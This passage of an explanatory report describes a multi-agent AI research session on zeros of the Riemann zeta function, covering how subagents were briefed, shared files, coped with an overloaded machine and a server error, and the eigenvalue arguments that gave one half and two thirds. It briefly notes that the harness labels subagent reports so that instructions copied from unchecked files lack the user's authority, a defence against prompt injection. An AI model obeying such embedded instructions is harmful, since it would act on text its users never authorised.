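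E2's brief includes no control objects, although Claude writes in the advice at the end of Appendix C that much of the search's discipline came from giving every agent the same ones. The orchestrator relied on the fourth task instead, and assigned the control tests to a referee after E2 had made its claim.

### A brief with the answer already in it

The orchestrator had launched rh-R2c-perturbZ less than seven minutes before E2, with a very different kind of brief. R2c was to settle the question still open in rung 2, which was whether a discrete Beurling system could have very evenly spaced "integers" and still have zeros far off the critical line. The orchestrator supplied its own candidate and asked R2c to verify it or show that it failed, rather than leaving R2c to search for an example.

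The construction starts with the ordinary primes and deletes some of them at random. Each prime p disappears with probability

2p^(β−1) · (1 + cos(γ log p))

where β is between 1/2 and 1, and γ is the height at which the new zeros should appear. For β = 3/4, a prime near one million has a chance of deletion somewhere between 0 and about 13%, depending on the cosine. The new "integers" are the ordinary integers that have no deleted prime as a factor.

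Deleting a prime p multiplies the zeta function by (1 − p⁻ˢ). One such factor has little effect, but the cosine makes deletions more common at regular intervals of log p, and together the deletions create zeros at β + iγ and β − iγ. The constant 1 in the formula keeps the probability from being negative, but it also creates a double zero at β. The orchestrator calculated that the integers would still be evenly spaced enough to answer the open question, and that the system would become the control object closest to the ordinary integers.

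It labelled the construction unverified and told Sumner that it seemed "slightly too easy". The brief was 26,052 characters long, more than four times the length of E2's. Anthropic has not published the brief's text, so the two cannot be compared more closely.

E2's assignment left more room for discovery than R2c's. R2c received a specific object and had to decide whether it worked. It settled the discrete question, although its answer was essentially a known theorem. E2 received an object to study, a goal and a method. The method turned out to be wrong, but the object and the goal were still useful.

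## How the agents exchanged results

Each subagent sent the orchestrator a short message when it finished and left longer documents on a disk that the other subagents could read. Subagents sent almost nothing directly to one another.

### From launch to return

E2's run shows how the messages worked. At 21:29:28 UTC on 3 August, the orchestrator called the Agent tool, the Claude Code command that starts a subagent. It supplied a one-line description, a name, the brief and the type "general-purpose". Five seconds later, the harness confirmed that it had started E2 in the background, and E2's record begins in the same second.

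Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for Claude Code, describes most of this as standard behaviour. A subagent runs in the background by default. Besides its assignment, it receives some information about its environment, such as the project's instruction files. The general-purpose type can use every tool available to subagents. The manual describes the software as of November 2026, so some details may have differed in August.

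The subagents ran in the background, so the orchestrator could continue with other work. For example, it launched E2 while R2c and E1 were running.

E2 then worked alone, and the orchestrator saw none of its tool calls or their output. At 01:03 E2 wrote a final message of about 1,900 characters, which the harness passed to the orchestrator as a notification. According to Anthropic, the harness marks such notifications as automated events so that Claude does not mistake them for messages from the user. It also adds a header stating that any instructions in the report do not carry the user's authority, because a subagent may have copied text from files or web pages that nobody has checked.

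The orchestrator usually read only a subagent's final message, not its files. It opened E2's proof only after two of the three referees had reported.

These messages were kept short because, as the manual warns, many detailed reports can use up a lot of the main conversation's working memory. If all 60 subagents had E2's limit of 300 words, their final messages would total at most 18,000 words. By comparison, E2 alone wrote more than 500 lines of notes, proof and report.

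### One hub and many spokes

In this arrangement, the orchestrator exchanged results with each subagent separately. The software also allowed subagents to message each other. The list of agents that E2 received at the start explained how to write to any of them with a tool called SendMessage. E2 sent no messages and received none during its run. Claude's history of the session, which Anthropic published, mentions no messages between other subagents either.

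E2's brief gave it no reason to contact anyone, because the orchestrator had told it which files to read and what to return. Nearly all the subagents on the list had already finished, but E2 could still have messaged them, since according to the manual a message restarts a finished subagent.

E2 rejected R4's operator within 50 minutes and later called for the retraction of R4's main conclusion. It recorded the correction in its own files instead of raising it with R4, which might have confirmed the mistake or defended its choice.

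Claude Code has a separate feature, which Anthropic calls agent teams, that lets agents cooperate more directly. One session leads and assigns the tasks, but its teammates also send messages to each other.

The hub arrangement was not quite complete, because subagents launched four helpers of their own. X2, which studied a type of exponential sum, started a referee to look for flaws in its work. E5 started one literature search, and a subagent that extended E2's theorem to Dirichlet L-functions started two. Launching helpers this way was also a standard feature, with a default limit, according to the manual, of three layers of subagents below the main conversation.

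According to Anthropic's announcement, the subagents "refereed one another's work". The referees reported to the orchestrator, not to the agents whose work they checked. E2 had finished before its first referee started, so it never learned the referees' verdicts or answered their objections.

Separating the subagents made them less likely to adopt one another's mistakes, but it also made the session depend heavily on what the orchestrator noticed and remembered. For example, R4's finding went unused until the orchestrator returned to it, although it could have helped any subagent studying the Weil form.

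The orchestrator also misattributed some work when it passed on results. It credited referee D with a repair of E2's proof that referee A had proposed and D had worked out in detail, and this error entered the draft paper. It also credited referee Y with a simplification that E2-pairs had written 15 minutes before Y first read it. Claude found both errors when it compared the orchestrator's summaries with the complete logs. Neither affected the mathematics.

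### Shared files

The agents shared longer results through files. Each subagent had its own directory, such as /root/rh-E2, and the orchestrator listed in its briefs which earlier reports to read first. The orchestrator devised this system itself; it was not a feature of Claude Code. The harness discouraged subagents from writing report files, but the briefs required them.

E2 spent its first seven minutes reading the main files in the directories of R4, N6 and F1, which came to 987 lines. It took the formula for ν_X from R4 and the conventions for writing the explicit formula from N6, but used nothing specific from F1. It retyped some short routines from R4's programs almost word for word but did not import the programs themselves.

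E2 also found material that the orchestrator had not mentioned. N6's directory contained a table of zeros that N6's report did not refer to, and there was another table in the directory of D2, which was not on E2's reading list. A 300-word summary would probably have left out by-products like these, so E2 probably found them only because the agents shared a disk.

E2 saved the required early report with its ninth tool call, 43 minutes after launch. That version contained only section headings marked "pending", so an interruption then would have left little to recover.

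The rule that all substantive reasoning should go into files was more valuable. By 23:51, more than an hour before it returned, E2 had written the whole argument for one half into its notes. If it had failed at midnight, another subagent could have continued from those notes. Its messages would not have helped, because it wrote only two before the final one, each a single line.

The brief also limited each message to 1,500 tokens, or about 1,100 words. The orchestrator may have set this limit because three subagents in the first search had stopped when they reached their output limit.

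E2-pairs shows how one subagent's files could save another from repeating work. When it started on the morning of 4 August, it read four files:

- E2's proof of the one-half result.
- A referee's verdict, which reported that E2's calculation with the primes matched a published theorem.
- A report by another referee, who had closed the remaining technical gaps without changing the constant.
- A new derivation of the prime-side calculation by a subagent that had not read E2's proof.

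Together these four files gave E2-pairs good reason to trust E2's analysis of the primes, so it kept all of that analysis and looked for a better way to use the eigenvalues. With only E2's proof, it would have had to recheck the analysis or take it on trust. The files were not conclusive, however, because other instances of the same model had written all of them and might share E2-pairs' blind spots.

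The orchestrator also told some subagents what not to read, to keep them apart. It forbade E2's first three referees to read each other's work, and it told the subagent that re-derived the calculation not to read E2's proof. Apparently no technical barrier enforced these instructions, since E2 could open D2's directory without special permission. The referees' independence therefore depended on their compliance. Anthropic has not published their transcripts, which would show which files they opened.

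### An overloaded machine

The subagents had separate working memories but shared one computer with 64 processor cores. Late on 3 August, its load average, which is roughly the number of tasks running or waiting to run, was 384 over the previous minute, or about six per core. The averages over the previous five and fifteen minutes were 379 and 354, so the overload was not just a brief spike.

E2 noticed the problem because its main experiment was slow. It started the experiment at 22:32, and the harness stopped the run after ten minutes, before it had produced any results. E2 restarted the program in the background, where the first row of its table took nearly three minutes. E2 then timed the parts of the calculation separately. Building a test matrix took about a third of a second, but finding the eigenvalues of a 558-by-558 matrix took about 8 seconds.

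The cause was that, by default, the numerical software split a calculation into many threads, which are streams of instructions that can run on different cores at the same time. This normally saves time, but on a crowded machine each thread has to wait for a free core, and threads that have finished their share must wait for the slowest one. When E2 ran a calculation of the same size on one thread, it took 0.033 seconds, almost 250 times less.

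The source of the load is uncertain because Anthropic removed the details of other processes from the transcript. Only a handful of subagents were running that evening, but a few could have produced the load, since six programs with 64 threads each would account for 384 tasks.

E2's own programs added to the problem. At 22:58 E2 changed its settings to use one thread, but the change did not take effect, and an hour later it found two of its programs still using about ten and eight cores. At midnight it wrote a short launch script that limited each program to one core.

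E2's attempts to stop the slow programs also went wrong. It used a command that stops every process whose command line contains a given name, such as "exp1.py". The command line of the shell running this command probably contained that name too, so the shell was stopped before it could make the other changes E2 had requested. This happened five times, and E2 never identified the cause.

Claude Code did not prevent this kind of conflict. The manual describes a default limit of 20 subagents running at once, but that limit does not apply to the programs they start. Other subagents running similar calculations presumably had the same problem, but E2 told none of them about the fix, so each would have had to discover it separately.

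The overload probably had little effect on the result. E2 wrote two more sections of its notes while the experiment ran, and it had spent much longer thinking than waiting for any single calculation. The final tables also agreed with the partial results from the slower runs.

### The server error and other interruptions

Seven of the 60 launches met with an interruption of some kind:

| Subagents | What happened | Response |
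|---|---|---|
| Two in the first search | Sumner interrupted the session before they began | They never ran |
| Three in the first search | They reached an output limit | A message restarted each of them |
| CX, which studied the positivity of the Weil form | A technical fault stalled it | The orchestrator launched a replacement |
| E2-pairs | A server error stopped it | The orchestrator read its files and resumed it |

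The failure of E2-pairs could have been the most damaging. The agent had worked for more than three hours, including 91 minutes of thinking without any visible output. At 11:49 UTC on 4 August, it began saving a section with a new inequality about matrices and a five-line proof. The server error interrupted it mid-sentence at 11:55, before it had written up how the inequality applied to the zeros.

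According to Anthropic, if an error cuts off a subagent's text, Claude Code asks the subagent to continue and reports a failure only if this does not work. The failure notice includes the subagent's last output. In this case the orchestrator would have learned very little from an unfinished sentence, so it needed the saved file.

The orchestrator opened E2-pairs's directory, found the proof and checked it line by line. It called the file "the most important thing to happen tonight". At 12:03, eight minutes after the error, it sent E2-pairs a 2,176-character message with a checklist of seven next steps.

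The message resumed E2-pairs instead of creating a new subagent. A resumed subagent keeps its whole history, including its tool calls, their results and its reasoning. A new one would have had the saved proof, but it would have had to reconstruct why E2-pairs had chosen this inequality and which alternatives had failed. The orchestrator had the final result at 12:14, eleven minutes after sending its message.

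The retained history let E2-pairs continue, and the file let the orchestrator judge the proof and assign referees X and Y to it before E2-pairs had finished.

This early start saved time but caused some confusion. The orchestrator did not yet know exactly how E2-pairs would apply the inequality, so it gave X its own version of that step. X found that one claim about individual off-line pairs could fail, but E2-pairs had not made that claim in its report. E2-pairs had also dropped a similar item from the orchestrator's checklist and used a simpler count, so the objection did not affect the theorem.

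## How subagent E2 reached one half

The orchestrator had asked E2 to find an upper bound for the number of zeros off the critical line by counting the negative eigenvalues of the Weil form. Within an hour, E2 concluded that this could not work. An hour and a half later, it counted the positive eigenvalues instead, which gave a lower bound for the number of zeros on the line. E2 did about two thirds of its hidden thinking in three pauses of 32, 22 and 15 minutes, judging by the length of the coded signatures in Anthropic's published transcript.

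### Why the negative index was no use

E2 finished reading at 21:36 UTC and produced no visible output until 22:09. It then set up its report, with headings all about the negative index, and proved the statement that the orchestrator had only believed to be a theorem.

The Weil form assigns a real number W(f) to each test function f. As the orchestrator had sketched in the brief, each zero on the line adds one positive square to W(f), and each off-line pair adds one positive and one negative square. A zero of multiplicity m has m times the weight but adds no further squares. E2 therefore corrected one point in the brief: over all test functions, the negative index equals the number of distinct off-line pairs, whatever their multiplicities.

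In the paper that Alpöge and Furman verified, Claude credits this part of the idea to Enrico Bombieri, who observed in 2000 that the negative index of a finite version of the Weil form equals the number of off-line pairs the form detects. E2, working only from memory and the brief, also mentioned Bombieri and called its own theorem "folklore-level".

The orchestrator had asked E2 to compute the index κ(X, T) and find the law by which it grows. At 22:18 E2 began to write down why this plan would fail. Computers had already confirmed that all zeros up to a height of about 3 × 10¹² lie on the critical line. For a test function concentrated on those heights, W(f) is a sum of positive squares, apart from negligible contributions from elsewhere, so it cannot be negative. The index must therefore be zero for every X and T that E2 could handle, and E2 wrote, "There is nothing to fit." A nonzero value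 would disprove the Riemann hypothesis.

R4 had found many negative eigenvalues, and E2 explained why they did not contradict this. On the prime side, the Weil form is

W(f) = ∫ |h(τ)|² ν_X(τ) dτ

where h is the Fourier transform of f, and ν_X is R4's estimate of the density of zeros, with an exact correction term. W(f) is thus a weighted total of the values of ν_X. The estimate dips below zero in places, but each dip is only about 1/log X wide, and a test function that uses the primes up to X cannot concentrate its weight on anything narrower. It always takes in the positive values on either side, which cancel the dip. R4 had studied a different operator, whose diagonal entries were the values of ν_X themselves, so each dip produced negative eigenvalues.

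The plan also had a problem that would remain at heights no computer has reached. A finite set of test functions can miss an off-line pair, so its negative index may be smaller than the number of pairs but never larger, and the orchestrator needed the opposite inequality.

E2 measured how serious this was by adding fictitious off-line zeros to a table of real ones, at heights from 100 to 2,200. By its most sensitive criterion, zeros very close to the line were almost as easy to detect as zeros far from it. But detecting all of them would take about as many test functions as there are zeros. The index can never exceed the number of test functions, so with that many, this limit allows every zero to be off the line.

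The orchestrator had also suggested bounding κ by counting the sign changes of ν_X. E2 estimated that a general bound of this type would be about log X · e^(4√X), or roughly 10¹⁸ for X = 100. The range of heights E2 later studied contains only 639 zeros.

### From a form to a matrix

To check its reasoning numerically, E2 then turned the Weil form into a matrix. It modified one smooth function to make d test functions, each responding mainly to zeros near a different height, with the heights evenly spaced across a chosen range. The entry in row k and column l of the matrix is the Weil form evaluated on the kth and lth functions together. With larger X, the functions can distinguish finer detail, so more of them fit into the same range.

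E2 could compute every entry either from the primes up to X or from the table of 2,000 zeros that N6 had saved. In the first test, with X = 1,000, the two results differed by at most about one millionth, while the largest entries were close to 10.

E2's first count for the prime side showed 33 negative eigenvalues, while the zero side had none. E2 had converted the matrix to perpendicular coordinates before counting. When it counted without this conversion, all 33 disappeared. In exact arithmetic, a change of coordinates cannot alter the number of negative eigenvalues. But this change was so sensitive to rounding that it probably magnified tiny errors in the entries enough to give some eigenvalues the wrong sign.

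The main experiment covered five values of X, from 100 to 1,000,000, and two ranges of heights, 50 to 1,000 and 1,400 to 2,400. None of the ten matrices had a negative eigenvalue, although ν_X was negative on 21–42% of each range. If the eigenvalues had followed the sign of ν_X, between 65 and 708 of them would have been negative.

E2 was confident enough of this outcome to write it into the program's closing text before the program had produced any rows. The experiment could still have proved E2 wrong, because the calculation used only primes. E2 stopped at a height of 2,400 instead of the 10,000 the orchestrator had requested.

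### The reversal at 23:48

At 23:48 E2 started a new section of its notes, headed "THE DUAL USE OF INERTIA", which contained the whole argument for one half. The inertia of a symmetric matrix consists of the numbers of its positive, negative and zero eigenvalues.

Take the zeros in some range of heights, and let

- s be the number of distinct zeros on the critical line,
- p be the number of distinct off-line pairs,
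- N be the number of all zeros, counted with multiplicity, and
- n₊ be the number of positive eigenvalues of the matrix.

Each zero on the line supplies one positive square, and so does each off-line pair. Restricting a form to a smaller set of test functions cannot create additional positive directions, a fact closely related to Sylvester's law of inertia. Therefore

n₊ ≤ s + p.

But an off-line pair consists of two zeros, which both count towards the total:

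N ≥ s + 2p.

Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives

s ≥ 2n₊ − N.

For example, suppose a range contains 100 zeros. If they were all off the line, they would form at most 50 pairs, and the matrix could have at most 50 positive eigenvalues. If the matrix has 75 positive eigenvalues, at least 50 of the zeros must be on the line. Fifty zeros on the line and 25 pairs off it would give exactly 75 positive squares.

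The direction of the inequality had ruled out the negative index, but here it helped. If the test functions miss a zero or a pair, n₊ can only be smaller, so the bound is weaker but still true. E2 did not need to know how far the off-line zeros were from the line or how they were arranged.

E2 had to account for zeros outside the chosen range. These contribute very small positive squares, which add as much to an index as large ones do. E2 therefore counted only the eigenvalues above a threshold larger than the combined effect of all the distant zeros. For sufficiently smooth test functions, this threshold becomes negligible as the heights increase.

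E2 claimed the result only for distinct zeros on the critical line. Claude's paper contains the same inequality for simple zeros on the line. It holds because a multiple zero on the line, like an off-line pair, supplies only one positive square but adds at least two to N.

### How the primes give three quarters

To use the inequality, E2 needed a lower bound for n₊ at arbitrarily great heights, where nobody can compute the eigenvalues one by one. It obtained the bound from two totals. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The trace of the squared matrix equals the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues. If the trace is positive, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

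n₊ ≥ (trace)² / (trace of the square).

Suppose the eigenvalues are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their sum is 4 and the sum of their squares is 6. These two totals alone are enough to show that at least three eigenvalues are positive, since 4²/6 is about 2.7.

Both totals follow from the primes. The formulas are simplest in the scaling of Claude's paper, where an isolated simple zero on the line has an eigenvalue of 1. Let the heights run from T to 2T, and let λ = log X / log(T/2π), which measures how many primes the calculation uses relative to the height. For large T,

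trace ≈ N

trace of the square ≈ (1/λ + λ/3) N.

The term 1/λ comes from the average density of the zeros, and λ/3 comes from the primes. Apart from a scaling factor, the contribution of the primes is

Σ (Λ(n)²/n) · (log X − log n) ≈ (log X)³/6

where the sum runs over the whole numbers n up to X, and Λ(n) is the same as in R4's formula.

When λ = 1, so that X is T/2π, the trace of the square is about (4/3)N. The number of positive eigenvalues is then at least about

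N² / ((4/3)N) = (3/4)N

and the number of distinct zeros on the line is at least about

2 × (3/4)N − N = (1/2)N.

E2 could not improve this by using more primes. Squaring a sum over prime powers produces a term for every pair of prime powers n and m, and the formula above includes only the terms with n = m. Hugh Montgomery and Robert Vaughan proved an inequality in 1974 that implies the other terms are negligible as long as X is not much larger than T. For larger X, E2 would have needed to know how often two primes occur a given distance apart, which mathematicians can predict but not prove. The method also fails with too few primes, because the lower bound is positive only if λ exceeds 3 − √6, or about 0.55.

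E2 recognised the 4/3 as the constant that Montgomery found in 1973. In its notes, it described its evaluation as Montgomery's own prime-side calculation, "which never needed RH". If the Riemann hypothesis is true, there are no off-line pairs, so n₊ is at most s and three quarters of the zeros are distinct. Without the hypothesis, each missing positive eigenvalue could mean a pair of zeros off the line, so the missing quarter could account for half of the zeros.

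The published record does not show when E2 first thought of this, though E2's hidden thinking might. By 22:31, 77 minutes before the full argument appeared, E2 had written its program for the main experiment. The program already had a column for the ratio of the two traces, with a comment that it gives the fraction of eigenvalues "PROVABLY positive". E2 may have added the column for its original task, since a lower bound on the number of positive eigenvalues also limits the number of negative ones.

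### The example with the primes up to 100

In the first completed row of its experiment, E2 used the primes up to 100 and heights between 50 and 1,000, a range with 639 zeros. Its family had 558 test functions, so the matrix had 558 eigenvalues.

The ratio of the traces guaranteed that a fraction of at least 0.808 of these eigenvalues were positive:

0.808 × 558 ≈ 451

By E2's inequality, the number of distinct zeros on the line is then at least

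2 × 451 − 639 = 263

or 41% of the 639. All 639 are in fact on the line, so the bound is correct but far from the truth.

The Cauchy–Schwarz step accounts for much of the shortfall. E2 also computed the eigenvalues directly and found that 540 were positive and 18 were too close to zero to classify. With 540 in place of 451, the inequality would give 441 zeros, or 69%. The count of 540 cannot be derived from the two traces alone because they contain much less information than the full list of eigenvalues.

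The same range gives better results with more primes:

| Primes up to | Test functions | Positive eigenvalues found | Positive eigenvalues guaranteed by the traces | Resulting bound on zeros on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 558 | 540 | 451 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 836 | 641 | 548 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 1,115 | 642 | 586 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 1,393 | 640 | 605 | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,672 | 641 | 615 | 92% |

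Once there are more test functions than zeros, the number of positive eigenvalues stops growing at about 640, and the additional eigenvalues are nearly zero. The count slightly exceeds 639, presumably because functions near the ends of the range are also affected by a few zeros just outside it. A rigorous bound would have to include those zeros in N and apply the threshold, so the percentages in the table are a little too high.

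The table is not evidence that the theorem could reach 92%. At these low heights E2 could use a computer to add up all the terms for pairs of different prime powers, even where X was far larger than T. The theorem concerns heights that increase without limit, where only the 1974 inequality is available to bound those terms. E2 described the percentages as only a consistency check, since computers had already shown that all of these zeros lie on the line.

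### Tests of the new inequality

E2 began testing the argument within minutes of writing it down, and the first results looked bad. For heights between 300 and 600, the formula predicted a proportion of +0.071, but two versions of the test functions gave −0.927 and −0.185, which are true lower bounds but useless because a proportion can't be negative.

The range was too short for a fair test. In the first case, the trace ratio collapsed after the conversion to perpendicular coordinates. In the second, the ratio was close to its predicted value, but the test functions also responded to zeros beyond both ends of the range. E2 had to include these in N, which rose from 203 to 278. E2 changed the program and used longer ranges. It eventually obtained +0.44 at λ = 1 for heights between 600 and 1,200, compared with a predicted 0.50.

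E2 tested the linear algebra separately. It invented arrangements of zeros with all, a quarter or none on the line, and found that the method never overestimated the number on the line. For the 504 actual zeros it used, all of which are on the line, the method gave a lower bound between 127 and 307, depending on the settings. For the invented arrangements with a quarter or none on the line, the bound was always negative. These calculations started from the zeros, so they did not test the formula for the primes.

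E2 tested that formula separately at greater heights, where it had no table of zeros. It computed the two traces from primes alone and compared their ratio with the predicted 3/4:

| Heights | Ratio divided by N (predicted 0.750) | Resulting proportion on the line (predicted 0.500) |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000–10,000 | 0.766 | 0.496 |
| 48,000–50,000 | 0.762 | 0.510 |
| 998,000–1,000,000 | 0.757 | 0.502 |

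The last row required the primes up to about 159,000. The ratios approach 0.750 as the height increases, which is good evidence that E2 had the right constant. A wrong factor of two in the prime sum, for example, would have changed the ratios by far more than their remaining distance from 0.750.

E2's test results are not evidence that the limit is exactly 3/4, and how fast the ratio approaches its limit, and from which side, depends on the test functions. According to Claude's paper, the ratio for the simplest functions in the published proof is still below its limit at every height a computer can reach. E2's tests also left out the threshold for distant zeros. They supported the formula for the traces, but the complete inequality still depended on the proof.

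### What E2 added to the brief

The orchestrator supplied the Weil form, the idea of restricting it to a finite set of test functions, and the observation that a pair of zeros off the critical line contributes one positive and one negative square. It also set the goal of a positive-proportion result like Selberg's.

E2's brief listed a proportion of zeros on the line as one of its targets, although the orchestrator expected to reach it by a method that turned out to be empty. Claude later contradicted the brief in Appendix C of the paper that Alpöge and Furman verified, writing that the line of research was "not aimed at proportions of zeros at all".

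E2 contributed the argument that reached one half. The orchestrator had not suggested counting positive eigenvalues, comparing their number with the total number of zeros, or bounding it with two traces, and it had not mentioned Montgomery's theorem. Anthropic reports that a text search of the files E2 read at the start found no reference to Montgomery, pair correlation or Sylvester's law. E2 never used the network, so it must have recalled these from its training.

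The ingredients were already known. Sylvester's law dates from the nineteenth century, Bombieri had interpreted the negative squares, and Montgomery had done the calculation with the primes. The new step was to combine the positive index with Montgomery's calculation. Claude writes in its paper that it knows of no earlier work that does this.

### "Too strong to be new"

At 00:33 E2 started writing a separate version of the proof "for hostile refereeing". It noted that one half would beat the existing record of about 0.417 and that "maximal suspicion is warranted". Fifteen minutes later it listed the ways in which the claim could be wrong, starting with the one that worried it most:

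1. "Too strong to be new". The argument was short and used tools from the 1970s, so either somebody had already found it or it contained an error that E2 could not see.
2. The estimates near the ends of the range of heights were incomplete. The prime sum can be very large at individual points, and a full proof would have to control its effect there.
3. The case λ = 1 was delicate. E2 avoided it by proving the result for every fixed λ below 1 and then letting λ approach 1.
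4. The smoothing of the test functions and the margins around the range needed details that E2 considered routine.

E2 judged that the last three could not change the constant and that only the first could invalidate the result. It had looked hardest for mistakes in the short steps, such as the claims that an off-line pair supplies just one positive square and that the standard formula for N counts both members of the pair. It also remembered the recent work of Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh as the closest precedent. As far as it could recall, they had not deduced an unconditional proportion of zeros on the line, presumably because they lacked the positivity that E2's method did not need. E2 was right, but it could not look this up.

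The list was a good guide to the uncertainty, but it missed the main gap in the written proof. E2 had wrongly assumed that its smoothed test functions were almost perpendicular to one another. The same kind of problem had caused the 33 spurious eigenvalues two hours earlier, and E2 had avoided it in that calculation by not changing coordinates. Subagents that later checked the proof fixed it the same way, and the constant remained one half.

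At 01:03 E2 returned its verdict, calling the theorem "claimed" and requesting referees. The orchestrator initially thought the claim was probably wrong.

E2 underestimated how far the method could go. It wrote that one half was the limit without new information about pairs of primes or "a genuinely new positivity input". But in the same notes it had also identified the step that weakened the result, which was the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The inequality guarantees that at least three quarters of the eigenvalues at λ = 1 are positive, but practically all of them are if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The next morning, E2-pairs kept E2's calculation with the primes and replaced the inequality.

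## How subagent E2-pairs reached two thirds

On 4 August, E2-pairs raised the bound from one half to two thirds by using information about off-line pairs that E2 had discarded. According to Anthropic's published transcript, it worked from 08:39 to 12:14 UTC, almost exactly as long as E2. The coded signatures suggest that it did about 80% of its hidden thinking in two silent periods of 91 and 24 minutes.

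### Two ways to improve one half

When Sumner asked for two thirds, the orchestrator went back to E2's formula, 2 × 3/4 − 1 = 1/2. It could try to raise the 3/4 (the guaranteed number of positive eigenvalues divided by N) or look for a better way to account for the off-line pairs.

Raising the 3/4 meant choosing better test functions. To reach two thirds this way, the 3/4 would have to rise to 5/6. The orchestrator gave this task to a subagent called rh-E2-kernel at 08:34. In the paper that Alpöge and Furman verified, Claude shows that the best choice is the one behind the Montgomery–Taylor constant. That choice raises 0.75 only to 0.7533, and the proportion of zeros on the line only to 0.5066.

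The pairs were more promising. E2 had used only the fact that a pair supplies one positive square, but the orchestrator had worked out both eigenvalues of an isolated pair. In units where an isolated simple zero on the line has the eigenvalue 1, they are

1 + A and 1 − A

where A is close to 1 for a pair very near the line and grows with the distance from it. If A is 1.5, for example, the eigenvalues are 2.5 and −0.5. Their sum is 2 for every A, the same as for two simple zeros on the line. But the sum of their squares is 6.5, and it is never less than 4, whereas two isolated simple zeros on the line contribute only 2.

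Off-line pairs therefore increase the sum of the squares, which the primes fix at about (4/3)N. If zeros did not affect one another, this would already rule out E2's worst case. With N/2 simple zeros on the line and N/4 pairs off it, the sum of the squares would be at least

N/2 + 4 × N/4 = (3/2)N

which is too large. If all N zeros were simple and on the line, the sum would be N. Replacing two of them with an off-line pair adds at least 2, and only N/3 is available, so there could be at most N/6 pairs. These contain N/3 zeros, which leaves two thirds on the line.

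This estimate gives the right answer but is not a proof, because neighbouring zeros affect one another's eigenvalues. E2-pairs had to find an argument that holds despite these interactions.

### A brief with a near miss

The orchestrator's brief for E2-pairs was 12,215 characters, twice the length of E2's. It reads like rough working, with "hmm", double question marks and calculations that start again halfway through. The orchestrator assigned E2-pairs the structure of the off-line pairs and the negative eigenvalues, and told it to leave the test functions to rh-E2-kernel.

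The brief also stated that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, Montgomery's method shows that the squares of the multiplicities add up to at most (4/3)N. Because multiplicities are whole numbers, the number of distinct zeros is smallest when there are N/6 double zeros and 2N/3 simple ones, for a total of (5/6)N. If E2's matrix also had (5/6)N positive eigenvalues, E2's formula would give 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 2/3, which the orchestrator marked "EXACTLY THE TARGET".

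The inequality m² ≥ 3m − 2 leads to 5/6 and holds for every whole number m, but eigenvalues need not be whole numbers. It fails for 1.5, whose square is 2.25 while 3 × 1.5 − 2 is 2.5. Zeros that lie close together produce eigenvalues of this kind, so the orchestrator judged that the inequality could not be made to work.

It also tried the weaker inequality x² ≥ 2x − 1, which holds for every real number because the difference is (x − 1)². Applying this to all the positive eigenvalues and adding up the results gives

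number of positive eigenvalues ≥ 2N − (4/3)N = (2/3)N.

The orchestrator put 2/3 into E2's formula and got 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, which was worse than the existing one half, so it dropped the idea. E2-pairs eventually used the same inequality, but only on the part of the matrix that comes from zeros on the line. It therefore didn't need E2's doubling step, which had turned 2/3 into 1/3.

The orchestrator recommended a different approach, based on higher moments. E2 had used the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares. E2-pairs was to find out whether the primes also determine the sums of the cubes and fourth powers, and how much these would improve the bound.

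### From 08:39 to the first experiment

E2-pairs had read the 757 lines of its four inherited files by 08:46. One of the referees had suggested counting all the nonzero eigenvalues of the matrix, which gives its rank, instead of only the positive ones. The referee had applied this to the whole matrix, where an off-line pair can add 2 to the rank. It had concluded that at least three quarters of all zeros are distinct and at least half are simple, but this gives no information about how many are on the line.

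The transcript then shows nothing for 91 minutes, until 10:17, and E2-pairs wrote no notes in that time. It first checked what rh-E2-kernel had done, to avoid repeating it, and then started its report by adopting the units described above, in which the two totals from the primes are N and (4/3)N.

E2-pairs' first program confirmed the orchestrator's formulas for the two eigenvalues at five distances from the line and measured how an off-line pair interacts with a zero on the line. The sum of the squares for a whole matrix contains each zero's or pair's own contribution plus a cross term for every two of them. For two zeros on the line, the cross term cannot be negative. For a zero on the line and an off-line pair, it fell from +2.46 to −0.19 as the difference in height increased.

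Because of the negative value, E2-pairs could not use the simplest proof, which was to add up a minimum contribution for each zero and pair. The cross terms might lower the total, so any valid inequality had to take the whole matrix into account.

### A question and five wrong answers

At 10:42 E2-pairs wrote a program to find how far the interactions could lower the total. The program replaced each zero on the line with a vector of length 1 and each off-line pair with a suitably scaled complex vector. The vectors could overlap freely, and their overlaps represented the interactions. The program then searched for the arrangement with the smallest sum of squares.

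E2-pairs tried 13 combinations of zeros and pairs, with 40 random starting points for each. In every case, the minimum was

(number of zeros on the line) + 4 × (number of off-line pairs).

For example, with three zeros and three pairs, the minimum sum of squared eigenvalues was 15, from eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. E2's Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees only 9²/6 = 13.5. The interactions could change individual eigenvalues, but in these experiments they never brought the sum of squares below its value for isolated zeros. According to a comment in the program, a general inequality of this form "would give 2/3".

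E2-pairs then looked for a general version that allowed vectors of other lengths. It tested five candidates over the next hour, and all were false. The first ones failed because a complex vector of the wrong phase (its angle in the complex plane) produced a matrix of zeros. Such a vector added nothing to the sum of the squares, but the proposed inequality still counted it as 4. An off-line pair of ζ cannot have the wrong phase, because the function's symmetry fixes it.

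The last candidate required the correct phase but still failed, because the search found pairs whose total weight, the sum of their two eigenvalues, was almost zero. For ζ, a pair observed with the complete set of test functions has a weight of at least 2, since every zero has multiplicity at least 1. E2-pairs concluded that the right-hand side of the inequality should depend on the weights rather than their squares, as 2m − 1 does in m² ≥ 2m − 1.

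After the 24-minute silence, E2-pairs wrote the inequality at 11:37 in the opening comment of a program designed to refute it. The inequality no longer involved the vectors. It used only the rank and trace of the part of the matrix that came from zeros on the line, and the number of positive eigenvalues and the trace of the pairs' part. The program ran 400 searches for a violation, each starting from random matrices, and found none. E2-pairs began saving a proof 11 minutes later, so it had probably found the proof during the silence.

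### The rank–trace inequality

Let P and Q be symmetric matrices of the same size. P has no negative eigenvalues, and its rank is at most r. Q has at most b positive eigenvalues and any number of negative ones. Write tr for the trace and ‖P + Q‖² for the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues of P + Q. The inequality is

r ≥ 2 tr P + 4 tr Q − 4b − ‖P + Q‖².

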